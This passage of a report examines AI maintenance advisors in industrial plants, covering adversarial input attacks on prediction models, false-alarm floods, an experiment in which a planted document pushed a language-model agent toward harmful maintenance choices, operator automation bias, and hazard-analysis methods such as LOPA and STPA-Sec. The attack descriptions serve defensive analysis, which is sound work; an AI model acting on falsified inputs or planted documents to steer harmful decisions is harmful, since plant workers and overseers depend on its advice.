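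On ordinary data, the models' errors were between 1.3% and 1.5%. When the researchers changed up to ten inputs, the largest error was 37.0% for the most resistant model and 62.8% for the least. They assumed that the attacker could already falsify the inputs and could run the model as often as needed, but didn't have to know how it worked internally. Each attack took about two minutes of computing.

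However, Roy and colleagues compared each prediction with the same model's prediction before the change, not with the true conditions. Even a perfect model would give a different answer if it were given the wrong inlet speed. Pressure loss in a channel grows roughly with the square of the flow speed. The attack could insert any speed from 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second, and going from the lowest to the highest would raise a correct prediction of the pressure loss by about 26%. Part of the reported error is therefore a correct response to a false input, which improving the model would not remove.

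The researchers argue that the models themselves are fragile, because random changes rarely produced errors above 30%. The comparison between attacks and random changes is weaker evidence than it appears, because in three of the four models, every successful attack on a single input changed the inlet speed or temperature. A random choice among 102 inputs picks one of these two only about once in 50 tries.

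The largest errors were also easier to detect. Every successful attack on a single input passed a standard statistical check on the model's output, but none of these attacks caused an error above 40%. When the researchers changed three or more inputs, at most 28% of successful attacks passed the check. Comparing models of different designs could also help, since an attack prepared on one model worked on another in only 2% to 36% of cases. The experiment again produced only wrong numbers, in this case thousands of them, and no operator or control system acted on them.

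### False alarms and alarm floods

An attacker can falsify an alarm without changing the measurement it is based on. Pump B might then have a high-vibration alarm but a normal vibration reading. A simple program can catch this contradiction, as well as the opposite case of a high reading with no alarm. The check fails if the alarm system calculates the alarm from a false reading, because the two then agree. At Buncefield, for example, all three of the gauge's alarms depended on the reading that had frozen.

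Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an attacker sends false alarms to an AI maintenance advisor, so the likely effects have to be inferred. For example, one false alarm can send a plant's only repair crew to pump B while pump A's bearing is failing.

A flood of false alarms can hide a real one without removing it. Suppose 20 pumps have urgent warnings, only one is genuine, and the crew can inspect three pumps a day. If the crew picks pumps at random, it has a 15% chance of finding the faulty one on the first day and will need nearly four days on average. Operators in an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven have only minutes. An AI advisor could shorten the search by ranking the warnings, but only if it has some evidence besides the alarms, such as vibration readings that the attacker hasn't changed.

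False alarms also take time from the people who are supposed to check the AI. Arunkumar and colleagues treat forced escalation as an attacker's goal in its own right, because an advisor that passes every decision to a planner is no longer doing useful work. They assume that each case takes a planner half an hour and costs $45, so 20 false cases would take ten hours. But planners under pressure might spend far less time on each case and miss the real fault.

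### From a false reading to a recommendation

Arunkumar and colleagues know of no earlier experiment that followed a falsified reading through a language-model agent to a maintenance decision. They gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, the predicted remaining life of engines in the FD001 dataset and asked it to choose a maintenance action. When its instructions included a written decision rule, the model made a harmful choice in 54% of the attacked cases where one was possible. The rate rose to 67% when the researchers also planted a document that blamed the odd readings on a faulty instrument.

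The model's mistakes in ordinary use make these results harder to interpret. With the same rule and no attack, it chose wrongly in 41% of cases. Without the rule, it recommended an overhaul for every engine in the 300 ordinary cases. The attack then had a success rate of zero, because the researchers didn't count an overhaul as harmful and the model was already recommending one for every engine. A plant that looked only at the attack success rate would have chosen the version that recommends overhauling every engine.

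Failing to follow the maintenance rule sometimes made the model's advice safer. In 102 of 300 attacked cases, the false prediction called for immediate maintenance, but the model recommended an inspection, which would have given a technician the chance to find that the engine was healthy. When the researchers added a check that made the model follow the rule, the share of harmful choices rose from 54% to 88%. A more capable language model would probably follow such rules better without a check. That would improve its advice when the readings are true, but could make it worse when they are false, unless the model also has evidence that the readings may be wrong.

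## Studies of operators: would a person catch bad advice?

A false reading can mislead even a model that follows its rules perfectly, so plants rely on a person to approve what the AI advisor recommends. This makes the advisor safe only if that person rejects most of the bad recommendations. More than two decades of psychology experiments suggest that people, including those with long experience, often accept wrong advice. But few of these experiments involved industrial plants, and nobody seems to have published one on maintenance planners.

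### Two ways to rely too much on a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of research, describes two forms. People may act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as when a planner approves a work order to take apart the healthy pump B. They may also miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). Approval can catch only errors of commission, because an omission gives the planner nothing to review. If the advisor never mentions pump A's bearing, for example, the planner may not look at the pump's vibration history.

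Much of the recent research measures only errors of commission. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, counts how often participants give a right answer on their own, then switch to a wrong one after seeing the system's answer. This separates automation bias from mistakes the participants would have made by themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, also counts people who switched to the AI's wrong answer, and acknowledges that this leaves out errors of omission. Suppression often depends on errors of omission, so there is little research on the kind of attack that should most concern people who run plants.

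The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. In a maintenance office, approving a draft may take one click, while rejecting it may mean looking up the pump's history and phoning a technician.

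People who have dealt with too many false or unimportant alarms respond more slowly to the next one, or ignore it. This alarm fatigue can build up over months even if the alarms come one at a time, whereas the operators at Milford Haven had too many at once. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear power plant operators, reports that frequent false alarms can cause operators to overlook critical ones, and that judging whether each alarm is genuine adds to their stress. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an issue brief from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that attackers could create false alarms on purpose to make operators less sensitive to a real attack.

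An attacker could therefore exploit either too much trust or too little. Planners may stop checking an advisor that is nearly always right, and so accept a manipulated recommendation. They may also ignore a real alarm if the advisor has raised many false ones.

### What practitioners want from AI

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting control systems to learn why plants seldom use AI that detects attacks, although researchers have developed a lot of it.

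The interviewees described the tasks of raising an alarm when the data look abnormal, coordinating the operators' response, and later analysing the data to improve the rules that trigger alarms. Practitioners often struggled with tasks other than detection, such as diagnosing what caused an alarm. Most of the detectors described earlier would not help them much, because they show that something is abnormal but not why. Fung and colleagues propose that developers build AI tools for diagnosis and the other neglected tasks.

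That is a sensible response to what practitioners need, but it would also give an attacker more to manipulate. An operator can often check a gauge to see whether a pressure is abnormal, but checking a diagnosis takes more knowledge. The people who most want help with diagnosis are probably the least able to tell when it is wrong.

The interviews also revealed obstacles to using AI, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that show practitioners how a model works. The low trust is probably a modest protection for now, since people who distrust a tool have a reason to check it. If the AI happens to be right throughout a pilot, staff could start to trust it more even though it is no more reliable, so a good pilot should also show them what the tool's mistakes look like.

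Eighteen interviews are enough to identify problems but not to estimate how common they are. The interviewees were discussing tools that detect attacks, and they might trust a maintenance advisor more or less than those tools.

### Experiments in simulated control rooms

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment with AI advice in a simulated chemical plant. Its 92 participants were mainly master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and put them in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had an ordinary alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out non-critical alarms. The third had the filtered alarms and procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI advisor.

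Each participant dealt with three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, which came with a flood of alarms, the operator had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating while a colleague repaired the cooling system on site. The researchers recorded how quickly participants reacted, how close they came to the correct settings and whether the plant ended up safe, shut down or damaged.

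*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 47 participants on the same simulated plant. All had on-screen procedures, and some also had the AI advisor, which gave the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm, and the exact value to set. Participants with the advisor reported a lower workload, and the results indicated that they were more aware of the plant's state. The two papers come from the same research project and describe the same three faults, and the 47 participants closely match two of the four groups of 23. They are probably mostly the same people, so the papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

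Neither design included a group that received wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the advisor's suggestions as optimal and recorded any departure as the participant's error. They found that larger departures went with worse outcomes, as one would expect if the advice was right. If the advice were based on a falsified temperature reading, the same scoring would penalise a participant who noticed the problem and ignored the advice.

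Abbas and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. A support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25% and raised their accuracy by 18%. Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that good advice helps inexperienced operators, but they didn't test whether a person would catch bad advice.

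In an older study, *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, participants ran a simulated process with a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then unexpectedly either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. While the aid worked, participants diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and had a lower workload. They were slower and somewhat less accurate when it disappeared, and their accuracy fell much further when it was wrong.

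An advisor that keeps running on false information is therefore more dangerous to a plant than one that crashes. The fail-safes recommended by CISA and ASD's ACSC handle crashes best.

Training might help, but perhaps only with the kind of failure that people have practised. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants operate a simulated process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the system missing faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later monitored the process more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses, and followed wrong ones as much as the other group. With so few participants, a small benefit could have gone undetected.

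*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a method for studying experienced power grid operators in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, with 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. Researchers could give such operators a few manipulated recommendations among many good ones. This test would be much more realistic than any of the student experiments and would show far better whether operators catch bad advice.

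### Wrong advice and explanations outside industry

Medicine has better data on wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions all correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

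| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. This resembles an attack on a trusted advisor that gives good advice until someone manipulates it. The radiologists might have been more careful at work than they were in the study, though.

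The effect can also be much smaller. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who trusted the AI less. The AI there performed poorly, whereas Dratsch's participants had just seen theirs succeed ten times in a row. This may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed.

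Vendors often suggest that an advisor should explain its reasoning so that people can judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside industry, tested this by giving people an AI's overall advice alone, or adding explanations, a breakdown by type of data, or both. People rightly followed or rightly rejected the advice in 61.8% of decisions when they saw it alone, and in 66.9% with both additions. However, the additions made people follow the AI more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

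The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how well participants could tell wrong advice from correct advice. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. If the four groups were about the same size, participants made the right choice in about 64% of trials on average. They must then have accepted wrong advice in about 15%, so the AI was wrong in about a quarter of all trials. By this estimate, participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, which is only slightly better than rejecting advice at random.

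In the earlier example, the planner caught 90% of bad recommendations, so only eight attacks in a hundred reached the technician. If the planner had caught only 39%, 49 in a hundred would have reached the technician. We don't know what share planners actually catch, but 90% would be far better than most people managed in these experiments.

Explanations could even make a manipulated recommendation more convincing. If someone has falsified pump A's vibration reading, the advisor will explain that the bearing can wait because vibration is normal. The explanation accurately describes the advisor's reasoning and gives the planner no reason to doubt it.

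### Do experienced staff overrule the software?

Many engineers would object that maintenance staff are nothing like students in a laboratory, because they have worked on the same pumps for years, can hear and feel a failing bearing, and often ignore software they think is wrong.

Much of the automation bias found in laboratory experiments may come from participants who had no reason to check the AI's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the studies that found it, the participants were online workers with no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and often no knowledge of it. In two others, the participants were experts but the task didn't match their work. Three more tested experts on a task from their own job and found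 much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten studies, not nine, so the survey contains a small counting error. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

Less reassuringly, most of the studies in the same survey that found automation bias asked people to predict something, and such tasks may increase the bias because they are harder. Estimating how long a bearing will last is a prediction. A technician can see that a seal is leaking, but it is much harder to tell that a bearing has 20 days left instead of 60.

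Staff have also noticed problems that the equipment didn't report. At Maroochy, a visit to pumping station 14 helped reveal the intruder. In a 2026 survey by the training institute SANS, human operators noticed 20% of the control system incidents that companies reported, and specialised detection tools found 38% (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). These figures cover only discovered incidents, so they don't show what share the operators missed. The Oldsmar operator, long the best-known example of an alert human, may have been correcting a mistake rather than catching an intruder.

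Nobody seems to have published a field study of how often maintenance staff overrule their software, or how often they are right when they do. The first figure alone wouldn't show whether staff catch bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people rejected the AI's advice in almost a third of trials, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes. A planner who regularly overrules the advisor may be reducing the risk of an attack while postponing repairs that the plant needs.

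Personal inspection is still the strongest part of this argument, because a person standing next to a pump doesn't depend on the advisor's data. It protects well against needless work, since the technician has to go to the machine and can see that it's healthy. Suppression is harder to catch this way, because the advisor influences which machines people visit. A plant can reduce this weakness by keeping regular inspection rounds that the advisor can't cancel.

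### What makes approval a real check

Approval is most likely to work if the planner has information the attacker couldn't have changed, such as a reading from a handheld vibration meter or a report from the operator who walked past the pump that morning.

The planner also needs enough time to use that information. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and the advisor drafts 60 work orders a day. Checking them all would take ten hours, so the planner will skip some or skim them all. SAP advertises a 40% increase in planners' productivity. If that means planners process 40% more orders in the same hours, each order gets about 29% less time, although some of the saving may come from typing rather than checking. Time alone may not be enough, since *Stuck on Suggestions* describes conflicting evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias. It would make sense to save the full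 check for equipment whose failure could hurt someone.

The authority to refuse matters because rejecting advice often means delaying production or spending money. At Texas City, a trainee signed off a safety step on a supervisor's instructions, so the signature did not serve as a check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with accountability and other factors. However, none of the control-room experiments tested what happens when a manager wants the operator to accept the advice. A written rule, such as OSHA's requirement to test safety equipment, makes refusing easier.

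Staff should also practise with an advisor that is sometimes wrong. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that this practice should include wrong diagnoses as well as missed faults. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports on a study in which inaccurate AI led to bad decisions. The researchers concluded that brief training and an AI that performs well aren't enough, and that organisations should test people and AI together, including when the AI performs poorly. A plant could do this by adding a few wrong recommendations to a training exercise and counting how many wrong and how many correct recommendations the planners reject. If it counted only the wrong ones, a planner who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

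Finally, staff can't realistically reject the advisor unless they can work without it. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, argues that the ability to keep operating through disruption should be a central aim of American policy on AI security. According to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026), SANS asked in its survey from the same month whether plants could keep up "safe production in manual mode, without centralized SCADA or DCS control" in their critical processes for longer than 48 hours. SCADA and DCS are the central systems through which operators monitor and control a plant. Of the 696 respondents, 15% said their plants were fully capable of this, 34% said partially, and 40% didn't know.

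Nearly half of the other 85% of respondents didn't know, so the 15% figure doesn't mean that the remaining plants would fail. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton calls them industrial security professionals. In the 2025 edition of the survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), the respondents' four most common jobs were all in security. Many of those who didn't know may not be the people who run the process. The answers are also opinions, not test results, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey.

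In a separate SANS survey of security executives, everyone who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, and 62% expected to get by temporarily on manual controls. Both groups could be right, since "temporarily" might mean a day, and the executives were asked about losing office IT, not the control system.

The 15% figure shows that few respondents are confident in their plant's manual fallback, which would matter if bad advice led to a failure of the control system or if an attack came through both the advisor and the control system. It doesn't measure how many plants depend on AI, because losing the central control system is a much bigger problem than switching off a maintenance advisor. A plant that couldn't run by hand for two days might still easily plan its repairs from the manufacturer's schedule and a calendar.

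Organisations probably need to practise a plan before they can rely on it. In a 2023 SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented plan for running in a reduced or manual mode and had rehearsed it, though that question didn't specify 48 hours. In 2026, the executives reported that only 58% of their incident drills required plant managers and frontline operators to attend, compared with 83% for office IT security. Christopher found in 2025 that organisations that included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. Well-run companies may be more likely to do both, but including the technicians costs little. For a maintenance advisor, the drill could be as simple as switching it off for a week and having the planners schedule the repairs themselves.

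## Hazard analysis that covers both accidents and attacks

Switching off the advisor for a week shows whether planners can manage without it, but not what could go wrong while it is running. Engineers look for such problems in advance with hazard analysis, in which a team works through a plant on paper and lists how an accident could happen. Plants have done this for decades, usually without considering attackers. Several newer methods also cover attacks, and one suits AI advisors fairly well because analysts can include advice and paperwork as easily as valves.

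### Random faults and deliberate attacks

A safety engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of many similar pumps. Because most of those failures are independent, the engineer can also estimate how often two pumps will fail together. A security engineer faces an opponent who looks for the weakest point and tries another when somebody fixes it, so past attacks are a poor guide to when the next one will come.

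The two professions therefore developed different methods and mostly worked apart. *Cybersecurity Consideration in Process Hazard Analysis* (Cormier and Ng, 2018) points out that traditional hazard studies generally consider only unintentional causes, such as human error or unexpected equipment failure.

Combining the two kinds of analysis could also leave developers with a poorer understanding of their system and hide conflicts between safety and security, according to a 1999 warning quoted in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018). For example, a password on pump B's local controls would keep out an intruder, but it would also delay an operator who had to start the pump by hand in an emergency, so someone has to notice the conflict and decide which risk is worse.

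### HAZOP and layer-of-protection analysis

The most common hazard study in the process industries is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of operators, engineers and safety specialists divides the plant into sections and checks each section against a list of deviations, such as high pressure, low temperature or reverse flow. For each deviation, the team looks for a cause, works out the consequences and lists the safeguards. In the two-pump plant, the team would consider "no flow" in the cooling-water line. If pump A stopped and pump B did not start, the reactor would overheat. The safeguards are the alarm, the SIS and the relief device, and if the team thinks these are too weak, it recommends more.

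Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) puts rough numbers on the serious scenarios. Analysts estimate how often the fault occurs, multiply by the chance that each protection layer fails, and compare the result with the frequency the company is prepared to tolerate. As an illustration, say that cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The response to the alarm fails one time in 10, and the SIS fails one time in 100. Then the expected frequency is

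0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 events a year,

or one event in 10,000 years. An "event" here is a cooling failure that neither the operator nor the SIS stops. The sum leaves out the relief device.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of the fault and of each other. Suppose bad advice causes the cooling fault, and the same advisor has told operators for months that the temperature alarm is unreliable. If they ignore the alarm, the analyst can give it no credit. If the advice has also led staff to leave the SIS bypassed after a test, the analyst can give the SIS no credit either.

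| Situation | Faults a year | Alarm response fails | SIS fails | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Advisor causes the fault and discredits the alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Its advice also leaves the SIS bypassed | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The last figure is a thousand times the first, although the alarm and the SIS are the same equipment in every row.

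Even a short period of wrong advice can have a large effect. If the advisor's advice defeats both layers 1% of the time (less than four days a year), the average rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011 events a year. That is 11 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from those days. An analyst would therefore learn more by looking for what the layers have in common than by refining the failure rate of each.

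Shared weaknesses like this also cause accidents without an AI advisor or an attacker. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol vapour recovery unit whose overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system. When the control system failed, so did the protection. Petrol escaped and could have caused a major fire and explosion.

Analysts don't always catch links between an initial fault and the layers that should stop it. After the Buncefield explosion, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) reviewed LOPA studies of fuel storage tanks on behalf of HSE in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. They were concerned about the quality of the data and the inconsistent treatment of these links.

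### Frequencies under deliberate attack

A figure of 0.1 faults a year is useful because pumps will probably fail about as often next year as they did last year. Attacks have no comparable rate. Their frequency depends on who wants to damage the plant and what they know about it, and attackers may change their plans as soon as the plant improves its defences. An attacker can also wait until pump B is dismantled before attacking pump A, so losing both pumps at once is no longer only a matter of chance.

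An analyst could guess the probability that an attacker has defeated both layers, but the guess would determine the answer. In the calculation above, changing the 1% to 0.1% gives 0.0002 events a year, and changing it to 10% gives 0.01, a 50-fold range that nobody has the data to narrow. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) extends LOPA to cyber attacks, but any such extension needs an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed.

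The numbers are more useful when analysts assume that an attacker controls the advisor. If the advisor can discredit the alarm but cannot influence the SIS, the table gives 0.001 events a year, compared with 0.1 if it can influence both. Preventing the advisor from influencing SIS tests and bypasses therefore cuts the frequency by a factor of 100 in this example, regardless of how likely the attack is.

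### Security reviews of existing hazard studies

A plant's HAZOP studies already list the ways an accident could happen, so they are a starting point for finding out what an attacker could do. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, Marszal describes a security review that reuses them. For each scenario, the reviewers decide whether someone who had taken over the control system could cause the fault. If so, they check whether that person could also disable every safeguard. If at least one safeguard can't be hacked, they move on to the next scenario.

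If an attacker could cause the fault and disable all the safeguards, the reviewers choose a security level from IEC 62443, a series of standards for control system security. They choose a higher level for worse consequences. Level 1 is for casual or accidental exposure, and level 4 is for skilled and highly motivated attackers with extended resources.

Marszal's example is a reactor with several catalyst beds and cold hydrogen fed between them. If the hydrogen valve closes, the reaction speeds up until the vessel and pipes rupture. The plant's two alarms and its SIS all run on computers, so an attacker could disable all three. The reviewers assign level 2 if the resulting fire could kill one person, and level 4 if a toxic cloud could kill several people outside the plant. The plant can reach level 2 with familiar measures, but most plants could reach level 4 only with difficult and expensive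 changes.

The alternative is to add a safeguard that doesn't use software. No relief valve could stop this reaction, so Marszal proposes a second temperature sensor that closes the shutdown valve through a simple electrical relay. Even an attacker who controlled every computer on the site couldn't interfere with the relay, so the scenario no longer requires any security level.

This is a good way to find safeguards that depend on the same computers, and it takes little extra work because the HAZOP study already exists. But the method needs one change before a plant with an AI advisor can rely on it. Marszal counts relief valves as unhackable, along with human work on mechanical equipment unconnected to a computer. Nobody can reach a relief valve over a network, but if an AI advisor schedules the valve's tests, bad advice can leave it stuck for years. A technician who closes a valve by hand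 may be following a work order that came from a computer. Marszal treats an operator's response to an alarm as hackable because the alarm passes through the control system, and the same reasoning applies to the work order.

Even the relay in Marszal's example closes the same valve as the SIS, so postponing that valve's test would weaken both. A review team could cover these cases by writing down, next to each safeguard, who or what schedules its tests.

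### Starting from the worst outcome

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed a more demanding method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). Analysts using it assume that an attacker already has the necessary knowledge and equipment, and access to everything, including the passwords. They focus on how bad the result could be rather than how likely the attack is.

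*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes how a company starts the analysis by setting a threshold, such as an outage that would cost more than $1 million to repair, and listing events that would cross it. The list should include events like past accidents and natural disasters, so that the team doesn't think only of obvious cyber attacks. The team then removes events that nobody could cause through a computer and scores the rest from 0 to 5 on criteria such as safety, cost, the length of the outage and how widely the affected technology is used.

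For each of the highest-scoring events, the team traces which systems the event depends on and where the company relies on "unverified trust". It works out what an attacker would need to know, then looks for an engineering change that makes the physical damage impossible. If there isn't one, the team watches for signs of an attack, guided by what it learned about an attacker's needs.

The method covers maintenance systems. Freeman and colleagues give maintenance ticketing as an example of the automation that an electric utility relies on. They also warn that technology from one vendor can spread a problem across many sites, which would apply to an advisor that a company uses at all its plants.

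In the two-pump plant, the team might discover that the planner trusts the advisor's record of when pump B last passed a test, which nobody checks. One engineering change would be to add a water tank above the reactor that feeds the cooling jacket by gravity when the pressure drops. Gravity works regardless of what the advisor recommends, though someone still has to keep the tank full and the outlet clear. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* also favours engineering changes that limit or eliminate the consequences of an attack.

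Assuming an all-powerful attacker saves the team from guessing at probabilities, but it also makes plausible disasters hard to tell from far-fetched ones, and a company can't afford to build a safeguard such as a tank for every scenario. The threshold can also miss suppression through an advisor, which might consist of dozens of postponed inspections, none of which would cross the threshold on its own.

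### Accidents as failures of control

HAZOP teams look mainly for deviations in the process, but an advisor that receives a false reading can cause harm while every component works as its designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, suits this problem better because it treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, whether or not anything has broken.

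Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses to prevent.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Identify the scenarios that could lead to losses.

The control structure is a diagram of who or what controls the process. A controller can be a program, an operator or a department. Each one gives instructions and forms a picture of the process from the feedback it receives. If that picture is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous that seems reasonable, as the supervisors at Buncefield did when their gauge stuck.

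### The two pumps under STPA

For the two-pump plant, the losses are injury or death, a release of chemicals, and damage that stops production. Three states of the plant could lead to them, and STPA analysts call these states hazards:

- **H1:** The reactor runs without enough cooling.
- **H2:** The reactor runs without a working standby pump.
- **H3:** A technician works on a pump that could start.

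In the control structure, operators run the pumps from their screens, the ordinary controller starts pump B when the water pressure drops, and the SIS can shut down the reactor. The planner controls maintenance through work orders, which technicians carry out on the pumps. The advisor sends recommendations to the planner and gets feedback from the data archive, the manuals and the notes on closed work orders.

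This diagram already shows a weakness. Pump B produces almost no feedback while it is idle, so the planner relies on old records and sees them mainly in the advisor's summary.

*STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives a fixed form for describing an unsafe control action. The description specifies who acts, whether they give or fail to give the command, what the command is, under what circumstances, and which hazard it leads to. An example is "The planner does not order a test of pump B when the test is due and the reactor is running (H2)." The circumstances are essential because taking pump B apart, for instance, is safe while the reactor is empty.

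Sometimes the relevant circumstance is another control action. Taking either pump A or pump B out of service is fine, but taking both out at once isn't. Torkildson and colleagues faced the same problem with a boat that had to turn and slow down at the same time, and solved it by listing one command among the circumstances of the other.

Analysts check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. For each way, the table gives an example involving the pumps, a general cause, and a design requirement.

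| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The planner doesn't order a test of pump B when it is due (H2) | The records wrongly show a recent test | A calendar outside the advisor sets the test dates, and only a named engineer can change them |
| Given when unsafe | The planner orders technicians to dismantle pump B while pump A has a known fault (H1, H2) | The advisor assesses each pump separately | A fixed program holds any order that would leave the running reactor without a healthy pump |
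| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The technician isolates pump A before pump B is delivering water (H1) | The instructions leave out a step | The work permit requires a measured flow from pump B before anyone isolates pump A |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | An operator keeps the SIS bypassed after a sensor test (H1) | A technician closes the work order without telling the operator | The bypass ends automatically after a set time and stays visible on the screen until then |

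An analyst can derive a safety constraint by reversing an unsafe control action. From the examples in the table, the analyst could write that the reactor must not run unless one pump is delivering water and the other has passed its test within the approved interval, and that no SIS bypass may stay in place longer than the work that required it.

Neither constraint depends on the advisor being right. This is a big advantage because analysts can list the states the plant must never be in, but not every mistake a language model might make. The table also shows where a gate would be useful, since the fixed program in the second row is one.

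The requirements can create new problems. If both pumps develop faults on the same day, the program that holds orders might delay an urgent repair, so it needs a quick way to escalate the order to someone with the authority to shut down the reactor. Ending the bypass automatically could shut the reactor down during a long test. A careful team adds each new requirement to the control structure and repeats the analysis.

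### Bringing in the attacker

William Young and Leveson extended the method to security under the name STPA-Sec. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) recounts that they treated security as another property a system has to maintain. Analysts follow the same steps, but in the last one they also consider deliberate causes, using guide words such as "tampered feedback". They focus on system weaknesses they can control because they usually know little about the attackers.

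For the pumps, most of the table stays the same. The records might show a test that never took place, either because of a typing error or because someone altered them. A separate calendar helps in both cases. But an attacker, unlike a typing error in the advisor's records, could also change the calendar, so the requirement needs an addition, such as a second person who approves every date change.

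*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes several further versions. In one of them, STPA-SafeSec, Friedberg and colleagues combined the safety and security analyses, added security constraints and linked the abstract diagram to the plant's real components. That link could matter a lot for an AI advisor. The planner gets information about pump A from the operators' screen and the advisor, which look like separate sources on the abstract diagram but may depend on the same sensor in the plant. If they do, the design would need a measurement from a separate instrument.

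The security extensions also help with conflicts like the password on pump B. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* describes work by Pereira and colleagues, who combined STPA with a NIST security risk guide to automatically detect conflicts between safety and security constraints.

STPA-Sec is weaker on stolen information. Torkildson and colleagues found that analysts can overlook a problem such as poorly encrypted data if it doesn't affect any control action. This gap matters for a plant with an advisor, because a thief with a copy of the maintenance records would know which safeguards were overdue for a test. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) later looked for a security method to fill the gap, and found that threat modelling based on data-flow diagrams complemented STPA-Sec best. In this method, analysts follow each piece of information through the system and consider who could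 read or change it.

### How the methods compare

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) claims that STPA finds everything the older methods find, and more. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons carry more weight.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, while failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the failure of each component. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used the methods to find the safety requirements of critical software. STPA was the most thorough and took the longest. The students had learned the methods in tutorials, so experienced engineers might get different results. STPA's advantage also seems to depend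 on the system, since STPA and FMEA gave similar results for a car's collision-avoidance system.

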